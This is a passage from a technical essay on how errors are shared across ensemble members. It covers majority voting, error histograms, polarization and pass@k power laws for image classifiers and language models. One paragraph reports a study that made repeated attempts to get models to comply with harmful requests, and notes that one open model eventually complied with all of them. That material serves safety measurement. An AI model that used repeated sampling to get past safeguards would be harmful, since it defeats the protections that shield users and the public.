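| 5 | 0.9% | 68.3% | 21.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 71.0% | 21.5% |
| 23 | about 0% | 83.6% | 25.1% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 30.0% |

Five members are best here, and 23 are slightly worse than one. Another of Liu's examples shows the opposite pattern, with the error rate rising from 25 percent with one member to 26.2 percent with five, then falling toward 20.8 percent. Someone who tested only a few small ensembles could therefore predict the wrong outcome for a large one. Liu proved that without further assumptions, no fixed set of ensemble sizes is enough to determine the limit. A small ensemble would perform almost the same whether θ(x) were 0.49 or 0.51 for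 every input, but a large enough one would almost always be right at 0.49 and almost always be wrong at 0.51.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed the rise and fall in practice in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. They asked the language model GPT-3.5 the same multiple-choice questions many times and took the most common answer. On high-school physics questions, accuracy rose and then fell as they used more answers. The same happened on 500 fact-checking questions, which they tested with 2 to 1,000 answers each. When they separated the questions by difficulty, accuracy kept rising on the easy ones and falling on the hard ones.

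For two levels of difficulty, they also derived a formula for the best number of votes. Let a be the share of easy inputs, with error rate θ₁, and let θ₂ be the error rate of the hard ones. When the overall error first falls and then rises, the best number is, up to rounding,

N* = 2 · ln[a(1 − 2θ₁) / ((1 − a)(2θ₂ − 1))] / ln[θ₂(1 − θ₂) / (θ₁(1 − θ₁))].

With the numbers in the table, this gives 4.6, so the best number of members is five. More easy inputs raise that number. Such reversals seem to be the exception in language models, however. *Best-of-∞* (2025) reports that, with a few exceptions, accuracy increases with the number of votes across data sets.

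*Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) considers a fixed collection of m classifiers, from which the system picks an odd number at random to vote on each input. Any odd number up to m can be the best one, depending on how the error counts are distributed. Suppose that two of nine classifiers are wrong on each of 90 percent of inputs, and six are wrong on each of the other 10 percent. One voter gives an error rate of 26.7 percent, three give 15.2 percent, five give 8.8 percent, and seven or nine give 10 percent. On the first kind of input, two wrong classifiers can't form a majority of five, so adding more voters brings no benefit. On the second kind, the three right classifiers form a majority of five if the system happens to pick all of them, but they can't form a majority of seven.

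Voting can do considerably worse than picking one classifier at random. Bax describes three classifiers that are each wrong on 10 percent of inputs. If exactly two are wrong whenever any error occurs, and each of the three possible pairs is wrong together on 5 percent of inputs, the majority is wrong on 15 percent. For m classifiers with an average error rate p below one half, the majority's highest possible error rate is 2p(1 − 1/(m + 1)), which approaches 2p as m grows.

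To find the best number of voters, Bax recommends running all m classifiers on a set of labeled inputs and counting how many err on each input. From those counts, engineers can calculate the expected error rate for any number of voters. This is at least as precise as drawing random voters and measuring their error, but it still takes many labels. With 101 classifiers and 10,000 labeled inputs, Bax's simplest guarantee puts every estimate within about 2 percentage points of the truth, with 95 percent confidence, but three and five members differ by only 0.3 points in the table above.

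### When wrong votes scatter

Under plurality voting, the most common answer wins, so with more than two classes, the right class can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes split. Eckhardt and Lee instead counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its programs were wrong, even if the wrong outputs differed, because they assumed that nothing else could take over a critical function in time.

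If θ(x) is below one half, the right class gets more than half the votes in a large ensemble and wins. If θ(x) is above one half, the result depends on how widely the wrong votes scatter, which Hansen and Salamon called the degree of confusion. Suppose there are three classes and members are right 40 percent of the time on some input. If all the wrong votes go to one class, a large ensemble will almost surely be wrong. If they split evenly between the two wrong classes, it will almost surely be right, because the right class gets about 40 percent of the votes and each wrong class about 30 percent. Liu shows that the difference appears with as few as three votes, where the chance of a right answer is 35.2 percent in the first case and 42.4 percent in the second, with ties broken at random.

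Chen and colleagues define an input as hard for a plurality vote only if some wrong class is more likely than the right one. If wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong classes, the right class wins with just over the share expected by chance, which is 10 percent with ten classes. About 36 percent of Jordan's 60,000 networks classified CIFAR-10 test image 776 correctly. A large ensemble would still get it right unless a larger share of the networks agreed on one wrong class.

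Wrong votes, however, tend to concentrate on a few classes, as Kim and colleagues note. Networks that misclassify a photograph of a dog will probably choose another animal, not a car or an airplane. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hard fact-checking question with four possible answers. The right answer got 34 percent of the votes, one wrong answer got 56 percent, and the other two together got 10 percent.

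## How do error counts distribute across a test set?

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their difficulty distributions, but anyone with trained classifiers and a labeled test set can approximate the real one. The method is to run all N classifiers on the test set, count how many are wrong on each input, and plot the share of inputs at each error count from 0 to N.

If every input were equally hard and the N members erred independently, each with probability p, the number of errors per input would follow a binomial distribution with a single peak near N × p. With a dozen or so members and a moderate error rate, few inputs would have 0 or N errors.

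### Two peaks on ImageNet

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, ran 13 networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and found that most images fell at the two ends of the range of error counts. The networks were mostly versions of ResNet-18, a common design for classifying images. They differed in starting weights, data order, learning rate, length of training and similar choices. Their accuracy ranged from 65.87 to 71.47 percent and averaged 69.05 percent.

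| | Right for all 13 | Mixed | Wrong for all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 48.2% | 37.5% | 14.3% |
| Equally hard images, independent networks | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.00002% |
| Only trivial and impossible images | 69.05% | 0% | 30.95% |

The second row is the binomial prediction, which puts 63 percent of the images at three, four or five errors. It gives about a 1 percent chance that even one of the 50,000 images would be misclassified by all 13 networks, but about 7,150 images were. The third row shows the opposite extreme, where every image is either trivial (all the networks get it right) or impossible (they all get it wrong). The measured histogram is closer to this extreme, a pattern Meding and colleagues called dichotomous data difficulty.

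Nearly half of an average network's errors, 14.3 of 30.95 percentage points, were on images that all the other networks also got wrong. The networks may have chosen different wrong classes for the same image, since there were 1,000 to choose from.

Since the 13 networks had much in common, Meding and colleagues repeated the count with 11 existing models chosen to be radically different. These included a small compressed network, a network with 152 layers, one that uses only small local features, and OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. This time an image could count as trivial or impossible even if one model's result differed from the rest. They found that 46.0 percent of the images were trivial, 11.5 percent were impossible and 42.5 percent were in between. The stricter definitions used earlier would put more images in between, so the two sets of results differ more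 than these figures suggest.

Meding and colleagues found that label errors had only a minor influence on the size of the group that every network missed, which was 14.3 percent of the images. Mislabeled photographs can end up in this group because networks that identify them correctly are all counted as wrong. Earlier work had found label errors in about 6 percent of the ImageNet validation images, so even if every network missed all of these, they would make up less than half of the group. Ambiguous labels do not seem to explain the middle group. By one count, which relied on an automatic filter to find doubtful labels, human raters disagreed on 9 percent of the images in the middle group and 8.8 percent of all images.

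The same two peaks appeared on CIFAR-100 and on an artificial set of pure noise, where the 100 classes differed only in how strongly the pixels varied. The pattern can therefore arise without natural photographs. But some noise classes were harder to tell apart than others, so the set had easy and hard inputs by design. Simulated difficulty curves with a single peak, including an exponential one, did not reproduce the ImageNet histogram.

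### Error consistency

To compare networks in pairs, Meding and colleagues used a measure called error consistency, written κ. Let c be the share of inputs on which two networks are both right or both wrong, and let c₀ be the share expected if their errors were independent. Then

κ = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀).

It is 1 when two networks are wrong on exactly the same inputs, 0 when their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative when they overlap less than that.

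On ImageNet, κ was around 0.7. Two networks that are each right 69.05 percent of the time have a c₀ of 57 percent, so a κ of 0.7 means they are both right or both wrong on about 87 percent of the images. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 79 percent of the time. If two networks have the same accuracy, κ equals the correlation between their errors, which Liu estimated from two answers per question.

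How the networks differed hardly affected their consistency. Changing the architecture gave about the same consistency as tiny random variations in a graphics processor's arithmetic. Smaller differences do exist. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* reports that networks whose training ends in the same region of low error repeat each other's mistakes more often than networks from different regions.

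Meding and colleagues then removed all the trivial and impossible images from the test set, without retraining the networks. Consistency dropped sharply, to near zero for many pairs. They concluded that the networks had learned different things and that the extreme images had hidden this. A large drop was to be expected, although they note that it was not automatic, since two networks could still have agreed on most of the remaining images. For networks of equal accuracy, the average consistency over all pairs depends only on the histogram. If the remaining images were spread evenly over error counts from 1 to 12, that average would be just 0.22.

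### A shared order of learning

The two peaks form early in training. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 networks of one design on ImageNet. At many points during training, they measured the share of networks that classified each image correctly, which estimates 1 − θ(x). Untrained networks guess, so the distribution of these shares starts with a single hump near chance. After a few passes through the data, often just one, most images are in a peak that every network gets wrong, and a small share are in a peak that every network gets right. Further training moves images from the first peak to the second. When they simulated independent networks with the same accuracy, the distribution kept its single hump, which moved toward higher accuracy.

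The networks therefore learn the images in much the same order. Groups of networks trained on separate parts of the data learned them in almost identical order. Stronger architectures first learned the images that weaker ones could learn, then went on to others. The same pattern appeared in 100 networks that assigned tags to programming questions. Hacohen and colleagues also plotted the largest share of networks giving the same answer, which is the agreement count divided by N. The networks gave almost the same answers even when they were wrong, so many of the shared errors must have been unanimous or nearly so.

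Learning is less orderly within a single network. Hacohen and colleagues found that a network rarely misclassifies an image after learning it. But Meding and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 changed its decision on an average of 12 percent of the images from one training pass to the next, though its accuracy usually changed very little.

Networks do not always learn a data set's examples in the same order. Hacohen and colleagues built artificial image sets that networks learned successfully, but in an order that depended on the random seed. The shared order also disappeared when they shuffled the training labels, so that the networks could only memorize them. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned a standard image set in an order only weakly related to the networks' order. Which examples are hard therefore depends on both the data and the kind of classifier.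 The members of an ensemble made up entirely of neural networks will probably find many of the same examples hard.

### A separate error rate for each image

With Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks, one can also check whether an error on one image makes an error on another more likely. Images 776 and 796 are each misclassified by many of the networks. If those errors were independent, 21.97 percent of the networks would classify both images correctly. The actual share was 21.83 percent, a difference that chance can explain. Of all possible pairs of the 10,000 test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percent.

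For fully trained networks, the θ(x) values therefore describe nearly everything about how errors are distributed. Unusually good test scores were mostly due to chance. The quarter of networks that scored highest on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other half. Jordan predicted from the θ(x) values alone that accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149.

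The prediction failed for networks trained for only four passes through the data. It gave 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56, because some of these networks really were better than others. It also failed for fully trained ImageNet networks tested on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as sketches.

The predicted spread also shows how concentrated the errors are. Its square equals the average of θ(x)(1 − θ(x)) divided by the number of images, so that average is about 0.021. Subtracting it from the error rate of 0.056 gives E[θ²] ≈ 0.035. So when one CIFAR-10 network is wrong on an image, another is wrong on it about 62 percent of the time, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.60.

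In two-class tasks that meet Jiang and colleagues' calibration condition, E[θ²] is half the error rate, so on average a second network repeats half of the first one's errors, whatever their accuracy. Jordan used this to predict the spread of accuracy almost perfectly on the 511 two-class tasks made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way.

### Polarization

Kim and colleagues call the factor that links the share of hard examples to the rate of joint errors the polarization of an ensemble:

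η = P(θ > ½) / E[θ²].

Suppose three quarters of the classifiers always answer "1" and the rest always answer "2". If "1" is always correct, there are no hard examples and η is 0. If "1" is correct for half the inputs and "2" for the other half, the second half are hard examples, E[θ²] is 0.3125, and η is 1.6.

If every image were either trivial or impossible, η would be exactly 1. It approaches its maximum of 4 only when nearly all the errors are on inputs where θ(x) is just above one half. Kim and colleagues conjecture a limit of 4/3, which is not far from the value of 1 for a histogram with nothing between the peaks. In their experiments, η was nearly constant for a given data set, regardless of architecture or training settings.

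Kim and colleagues proved only that, with high probability, η is no more than the larger of 4/3 and a number calculated from a labeled sample. That number can exceed 4/3, and often does for networks that fit their training data poorly. Most of their ensembles had five networks, so the measured θ(x) could take only six values.

Polarization links disagreement to the error rate of the vote. With two classes, E[θ²] equals p − D/2, where p is the error rate of a single member and D is the share of inputs on which two members disagree. Ignoring ties, the majority's error rate is at most η(p − D/2). With more classes, two members can disagree while both are wrong, so half the rate of such disagreements must be added inside the brackets. For Jordan's networks, E[θ²] is about 0.035, so if the conjecture holds for them, a majority vote would be wrong on at most 4.6 percent of the test images, compared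 with 5.6 percent for a single network. Kim and colleagues also used the value 4/3 to predict the error of larger ensembles from only three networks, and their predictions were close to the measured error on several image sets.

### Commercial systems and language models

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, found the same pattern in products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three systems for each of three tasks, on eleven data sets in all. On every data set, all three systems were right together, and wrong together, more often than they would be if their errors were independent. On a set of spoken digits, for example, the systems were wrong on 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent of the recordings. Independent errors would make all three wrong on 2.7 percent, but all three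 were wrong on 12.9 percent. The share that all three got wrong was often about half the error rate of the most accurate system. The same was true of the 13 ImageNet networks, where the most accurate network was wrong on 28.5 percent of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3 percent.

Language models also tend to get the same questions wrong. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models from six providers. All twelve were right on 47.1 percent of the questions and all twelve were wrong on 3.5 percent. If the questions were equally hard and the models erred independently, with an average accuracy of about 82 percent, all twelve would be right on about 10 percent and all wrong on practically none. On 94 of the 107 questions they all missed, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer.

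These models were more accurate than the 13 ImageNet networks, but a larger share of the inputs, 49.4 percent, was in the middle. One likely reason is that the models varied more in ability. Their accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam ranged from 67.5 to 94.7 percent, and the share of questions that all models get right cannot exceed the accuracy of the weakest.

On a hard enough test, most inputs are ones that every model gets wrong. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) describes 423 questions that require difficult web searches. Five models with built-in search attempted them, and none could answer 244, or 57.7 percent. Only one model answered each of another 49.

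Adding members to an ensemble does not necessarily eliminate the examples that every member gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Chen then tried to predict this rate from the correlations between pairs of models' errors, using a statistical model in which part of each problem's difficulty is common to all members. The prediction was 2.1 percent, and fitting a separate correlation to every pair raised it only to 2.3 percent. Predictions based on pairwise correlation can therefore badly underestimate how often every member fails, so engineers who need that figure have to count the failures directly.

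Question format also affects the share of questions that every model gets wrong. When the models had to write answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from a list, all of them were wrong on 12.7 percent, and Chen attributes the high figure to the format rather than the subject. In a large panel answering multiple-choice questions, at least one model will often guess right.

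### How the shape changes as accuracy rises

As accuracy rises, the peak of inputs that every member gets right grows and the peak of inputs that every member gets wrong shrinks. But improvements to a single system mostly correct errors on inputs that at least one other system already gets right. Toups and colleagues followed the commercial systems from 2020 to 2022 and looked at each case in which one improved by at least half a percentage point. On average, inputs that both other systems had missed made up 27 percent of the errors it could have corrected but only 10 percent of those it did correct. Amazon's system for judging whether reviews are positive corrected 303 errors, none of them on reviews that both of its competitors had misjudged. The errors that remain after such improvements are therefore more often shared.

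Chen's results for a smaller panel of 15 models fit this picture. On a mix of older, easier tests, the best model was wrong on 7.7 percent of the questions and all 15 were wrong on 3.3 percent, so all 15 shared 43 percent of the best model's errors. On a harder test, the best model was wrong on 15.0 percent and all 15 on 3.0 percent, which is only a fifth of the best model's errors. These shares rest on few all-wrong questions, 16 in the easier mix and 6 in the harder test. The tests also differ in subject and format, so the difference in accuracy may not explain the drop in shared errors.

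Two ensembles with the same average accuracy can have different histograms of errors per image. Jordan lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks to about 87.5 percent either by removing 80 percent of the training data or by training without data augmentation. A large ensemble of the networks trained on less data was right on 89.8 percent of the test images, compared with 91.2 percent for the networks trained without augmentation. More of the errors made by the networks without augmentation must have been on images where the other networks could outvote them.

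Some images even become harder as networks improve. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tracked the probability of a right answer on individual images as training raised overall accuracy. The probability rose on many images but fell on some. One photograph labeled "Dalmatian" also contained a soccer ball, which only the more accurate networks detected, and this made them less likely to choose the correct label. Kaplun and colleagues collected 1,000 images, with few label errors, on which accuracy fell by nearly 20 percent as accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set rose by 20 percent. Such reversals were much less common in pre-trained networks, even at the same overall accuracy.

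## Why can the distribution of error counts look exponential?

The ImageNet histogram rises again at its far end, where every network is wrong. With more accurate classifiers, the inputs that every member gets wrong can be so rare that this second peak is barely visible. The histogram may then look exponential, with no errors on most inputs and each further bar roughly the same fraction of the height of the one before.

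If all inputs were equally hard and the members erred independently, the ratio of each bar to the one before it would fall as the error count rose. The ratio stays roughly constant because the histogram pools inputs with different error rates θ(x). Hansen and Salamon suggested in 1990 that θ(x) itself might follow an exponential distribution, using an argument based only on the average error rate.

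### A guess from the average alone

Suppose an engineer knows that members are wrong on a fraction p of inputs, and nothing else. Countless difficulty distributions have that average. The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for choosing among them: take the one with the highest entropy, because any other would add structure that the known facts do not support. If ρ(θ) is the density of inputs at error rate θ, the task is to maximize

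−∫ ρ(θ) ln ρ(θ) dθ, subject to ∫ ρ(θ) dθ = 1 and ∫ θ ρ(θ) dθ = p,

with every integral running from 0 to 1.

A small rearrangement gives the answer. Take three equally spaced error rates, θ − d, θ and θ + d, and move a little probability from the middle one, half to each side. The average error rate stays the same, while the entropy changes by an amount proportional to

2 ln ρ(θ) − ln ρ(θ − d) − ln ρ(θ + d).

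At the maximum this must be zero, or else a small move in one direction or the other would raise the entropy further. So the value of ln ρ at any point is the average of its values at equal distances on either side, which makes ln ρ a straight line and ρ an exponential:

ρ(θ) = λ e^(−λθ) / (1 − e^(−λ)), where λ satisfies p = 1/λ − 1/(e^λ − 1).

When the average error rate p is small, λ is close to 1/p, so λ is about 20 for p = 0.05. At p = 0.5, λ is zero and every error rate is equally likely.

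This is a guess made without data on difficulty, and it includes no mechanism by which photographs, labels or training would produce an exponential distribution. The result also depends on the scale chosen for difficulty. Maximizing the entropy on the scale of √θ instead of θ would give a density proportional to e^(−λθ)/√θ, which has more inputs close to zero and a heavier tail than the exponential. With an average error rate of 5 percent, two random members would both be wrong on 0.75 percent of inputs under that density, and on 0.5 percent under the exponential.

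### Ten members with a 5 percent error rate

The density 19(1 − θ)^18 is easier to work with than a true exponential and has almost the same shape, because ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small. Its average is exactly 0.05. To get the share of inputs on which k of ten members are wrong, average the binomial formula over this density:

P(k) = C(10, k) · 19 · ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(28 − k) dθ = C(10, k) · 19 · k! (28 − k)! / 29!.

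For k = 0 this is 19/29, or about 0.655. Dividing each share by the one before cancels most of the factorials:

P(k + 1) / P(k) = (10 − k) / (28 − k).

In the mixture, the ratio of the probability of k + 1 errors to that of k errors starts at 10/28, or 0.36, and is still 0.25 at k = 4. For a plain binomial with the same average error rate, the ratio is (10 − k) / (19(k + 1)), which starts higher but drops quickly because of the k + 1 in the denominator. In the mixture, the k! from the integral puts a matching k + 1 in the numerator, and the two cancel.

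| Members wrong | Mixed difficulty | Ratio to the row above | Equal difficulty | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.5% | | 59.9% | |
| 1 | 23.4% | 0.36 | 31.5% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 7.8% | 0.33 | 7.5% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.31 | 1.0% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.67% | 0.28 | 0.10% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.25 | 0.006% | 0.06 |

On a logarithmic scale, the mixed shares lie close to a straight line, while the equal-difficulty shares bend sharply downward. Out of 10,000 test inputs, about 328 would have three or more errors under mixed difficulty, compared with 115 under equal difficulty.

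We can also explain the slow decline by imagining that the members answer one at a time. The first has a 1/20 chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong rises to 2/21. After two errors in a row, the chance of another is 3/22, then 4/23 after three, and so on. If all examples were equally hard, it would stay at 1/20.

A ratio of about one third is not a property of the inputs alone. When θ is small, the number of errors on an input is roughly Poisson with mean Nθ, meaning that k errors have probability e^(−Nθ)(Nθ)^k/k!. Averaging this over an exponential density with mean p gives

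P(k) ≈ (1 − r) · r^k, with r = Np / (1 + Np).

Each bar of the histogram is then a constant fraction r of the one before. On the same inputs, r is 1/3 for ten members with a 5 percent error rate, 1/2 for twenty such members, and 5/6 for a hundred. The slopes of two histograms are therefore comparable only if the ensembles are the same size.

### Similar bars, different tails

The tall bars contain very little information about how often all ten members would be wrong, so fitting an exponential to them is an unreliable way to estimate that rate. Every distribution in the next table has an average error rate of 5 percent, except the row that includes inputs the members always get wrong, where it is 5.1 percent.

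| How θ varies across inputs | No errors | One | Two | Three | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density 19(1 − θ)^18 | 65.5% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 1 in 20 million |
| Exponential with λ = 20 | 65.9% | 23.0% | 7.7% | 2.4% | 1 in 2.9 million |
| Two levels: 0.028 for 82.6% of inputs, 0.154 for the rest | 65.4% | 24.0% | 7.2% | 2.5% | 1 in 780 million |
| Density 19(1 − θ)^18 for 99.9%, always wrong for 0.1% | 65.5% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 1 in 1,000 |
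| Always 0.05 | 59.9% | 31.5% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 1 in 10 trillion |

The true exponential and 19(1 − θ)^18 give almost the same share of inputs with no errors, but the exponential gives about seven times the chance that all ten members fail. The two curves are close where θ is small, and nearly all the inputs are there. At larger θ, 19(1 − θ)^18 drops toward zero faster.

A histogram can look exponential even when there are only two kinds of input. In the two-level row, no input has an error rate above 0.154, yet with a test set of 1,000 inputs, the row's bars would be hard to tell apart from those of the smooth densities. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is therefore weak evidence that difficulty is exponentially distributed.

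Replacing one input in a thousand with one that every member gets wrong leaves the first four bars unchanged at the precision shown, but makes unanimous failure about 20,000 times as common. A test set of 1,000 inputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no such input.

The assumed tail also affects what an engineer should conclude from an input that all ten members get wrong. Under the density 19(1 − θ)^18, the expected error rate of that input is 11/30, or about 0.37. The engineer would conclude that the input is moderately difficult, that the ten members were extraordinarily unlucky, and that more members would probably outvote the error. But if one input in a thousand has an error rate of 1, this input is almost certainly one of them, and adding members would not help.

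### How much N members can reveal

A larger test set makes each bar more precise, but different difficulty distributions can still produce the same histogram. The binomial formula for k errors among N members is a polynomial in θ of degree N, so its average over the inputs depends only on the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θ^N. These are the first N moments of the difficulty distribution, and any two distributions that share them give exactly the same histogram.

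The jth moment, the average of θ^j, is the chance that j random members are all wrong. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, estimate it from the error counts. If E of the N members are wrong on an input, then C(E, j)/C(N, j) is the share of j-member groups in which every member is wrong, and the average of that share over the inputs estimates the moment. Their method then searches for a distribution whose moments are close to these estimates.

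A few moments are sometimes enough to determine a distribution. In an example from Tian and colleagues, someone tosses each of many coins twice. A quarter of the coins land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and half land heads once and tails once. Almost all the coins must then be fair, because substantial variation in their biases would produce more matching pairs. Even a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair.

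In general, though, the ambiguity is large. Suppose two members are each wrong on 5 percent of inputs and both wrong on 0.476 percent, as the density 19(1 − θ)^18 predicts. The same figures would arise if about half the inputs were never wrong and the rest had an error rate of 0.095. Ten members would then all be wrong on about 3 inputs in 100 billion. The figures would also arise if 0.25 percent of inputs were always wrong and the rest had an error rate of 0.048, but ten members would then all be wrong on at least 1 input in 400. We could not tell these cases apart by testing only two members, however many inputs we used.

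Ten members constrain the difficulty distribution more tightly but still don't determine it. A distribution with just six difficulty levels produces exactly the same ten-member histogram as 19(1 − θ)^18. Tian and colleagues measured the error of an estimated distribution by how far, on average, its probability must be moved to turn it into the true one. They proved that with N members, any method has an expected error above 1/(4N) for some difficulty distribution. For ten members that is 0.025, half the average error rate in the worked example. This limit concerns the worst case, and many distributions are easier to recover. With enough inputs, their own method gets within about π/N. Plotting the fraction of wrong members for each input does worse for large N. Its error shrinks only like 1/√N, because chance spreads the fractions out even when every input is equally hard.

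Statisticians usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming a shape for the distribution. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes two common choices, a small number of difficulty levels or a standard family of curves such as the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1)(1 − θ)^(b − 1). The worked example uses a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 19. This kind of assumption makes the fit unique, but it also determines the part of the tail that the counts cannot.

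The same limitation affects tests of language models that attempt each problem several times. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that n attempts per problem can in general only narrow pass@k to a range when k is greater than n, even with an unlimited number of problems. Assuming a Beta curve gives a single value within that range. The assumption may be useful, but it can't be established from the counts alone.

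### Image classifiers and the exponential guess

A peer reviewer of the ImageNet study suggested that difficulty might decay exponentially, with many easy images and progressively fewer harder ones. Meding and colleagues tested this by simulation. They divided difficulty into steps of 0.01, used an exponential curve to set the number of images in each step, and drew binomial error counts for 13 networks. They matched the average difficulty to the measured average, then repeated the simulation with an S-shaped curve. Neither simulated histogram came close to the real one. They concluded that a better match needs a U-shaped difficulty distribution, with many images at both extremes.

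At ImageNet's average error rate of 30.95 percent, the maximum-entropy density has λ ≈ 2.5. The formulas above then predict that all 13 networks would be right on 16.7 percent of the images and all wrong on 1.9 percent. The measured shares were much larger, at 48.2 and 14.3 percent.

Accounting for the correlation between two networks' errors, which was about 0.7 on ImageNet, fixes most of this problem. A Beta distribution with that correlation and the same average error rate has a ≈ 0.13 and b ≈ 0.30, which makes it U-shaped. It predicts that all 13 networks would be right on about 49 percent of the images and all wrong on about 14 percent. This close match does not prove that difficulty follows a Beta distribution, since other distributions share its first 13 moments, but it does suggest that the exponential guess failed because the average error rate alone was too little information. Adding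 the rate of joint errors as a constraint would also change the maximum-entropy density, making it proportional to exp(−λθ − μθ²). A high enough rate of joint errors makes μ negative and the density U-shaped.

The exponential guess can also be wrong when accuracy is high. If the error rate θ has an exponential density with a small mean p, the mean of θ² is about 2p², so two members fail together about twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. For Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, p is 0.056, so an exponential density would put the mean of θ² near 0.006. The actual mean is about 0.035, which is 11 times p².

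These networks repeat each other's errors too often for the tail to be exponential. When one network misclassifies an image, a second does too with a probability of about 0.62, and each further shared error either raises this probability or leaves it unchanged. With an average error rate of 0.056, ten networks must therefore all be wrong on at least 0.056 × 0.62⁹ of the images, or about 0.08 percent. The share is at most 3.4 percent, which it would reach if as many of the joint errors as possible came from images that every network misses. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, these bounds correspond to 8 and 340 images. An exponential density with the same average predicts about one image in a million, or 0.01 images in the test set.

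The exponential shape is more plausible for a task with no cluster of inputs that nearly every member gets wrong. Even for such a task, a good fit to the tall bars cannot establish that the cluster is absent, as the table of similar histograms shows.

### Decay as members are added

The chance that every member is wrong also decays as the number of members N grows, but it follows a different law from the distribution of error counts at a fixed N. On an input x with error rate θ(x), this chance is θ(x)^N, which is exactly exponential in N. The average over inputs usually falls more slowly. For instance, if every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally common, the average is 1/(N + 1), which is 10 percent for nine members and 1 percent for 99. By comparison, on an input with θ(x) = 0.5, nine members are all wrong only 0.2 percent of the time.

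The average falls slowly because hard inputs make up a growing share of those that every member gets wrong. As members are added, at least one soon gets each easy input right, but when θ is close to 1, it usually takes many more members before one is right.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this to explain a puzzle about language models. Earlier researchers had let models make up to 10,000 attempts at each of many problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, k, following a·k^(−b). When nearly all problems are solved, this quantity is close to the share left unsolved. But if attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts at a particular problem fail should shrink exponentially as k grows.

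Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both patterns in the same data. They looked at Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and at attempts to make commercial and open models comply with 159 harmful requests. The measure fell exponentially with the number of attempts on each problem or request, and as a power law across the whole set for every model except one. For Pythia, the exponent b rose from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. If those power laws held throughout, halving the measure would take about 36 times as many attempts with the smallest model and 6.5 times as many with the largest.

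They also proved which difficulty distributions produce this behavior. Let s = 1 − θ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the density of problems near s = 0 is close to C·s^(b − 1), the average failure rate for large k is close to

C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in k requires a density of that form. The reason is that k attempts solve most problems with s well above 1/k and few with s well below it. The share of problems below 1/k shrinks like k^(−b), and the failure rate shrinks with it. If the density is continuous and above zero at s = 0, then b is 1 and the failure rate falls like 1/k.

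Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was the exception. Its failures fell faster than any power law because every harmful request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts. No group of requests had success rates close to zero, which would have slowed the average decline.

By the theorem, the two smooth densities from the ten-member table also behave very differently in large ensembles. The exponential with λ = 20 is tiny but not zero at θ = 1, so the chance that all N members are wrong eventually falls in proportion to 1/N. The density 19(1 − θ)^18 is zero at θ = 1, and the chance eventually falls in proportion to N^(−19). With ten members, the two chances differ by a factor of seven. With 100 members, they are about 5 in 10 billion and 2 in 10²², which differ by a factor of more than two trillion. The ten-member histograms of these densities look almost identical, so extrapolating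 from one of them to a much larger ensemble would be little more than a guess.

Schaeffer and colleagues extrapolate by fitting a curve to the success rates and calculating the power law from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, their estimates had about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a line to the failure rates directly. Because n attempts cannot measure a success rate between 0 and 1/n, they fit the total share of problems in that range instead of their individual rates. The fitted curve then determines how those problems are spread within that range. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a Beta curve fitted this way to success rates drawn from a uniform distribution puts too much weight on the hardest problems.

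It is an open question why so many test sets have the right kind of tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who design tests deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to data with a striking pattern such as a power law. Neither reason would apply to the inputs a classifier receives in ordinary use.

Their converse theorem also assumes that no share of the problems is strictly impossible. If some share of inputs has θ = 1, the chance that every member is wrong eventually levels off at that share instead of continuing to fall exponentially or as a power law. In the table row where members always get one input in a thousand wrong, the chance is already at that level with ten members and would still be there with a million.

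## Why does agreement fail on rare hard examples?

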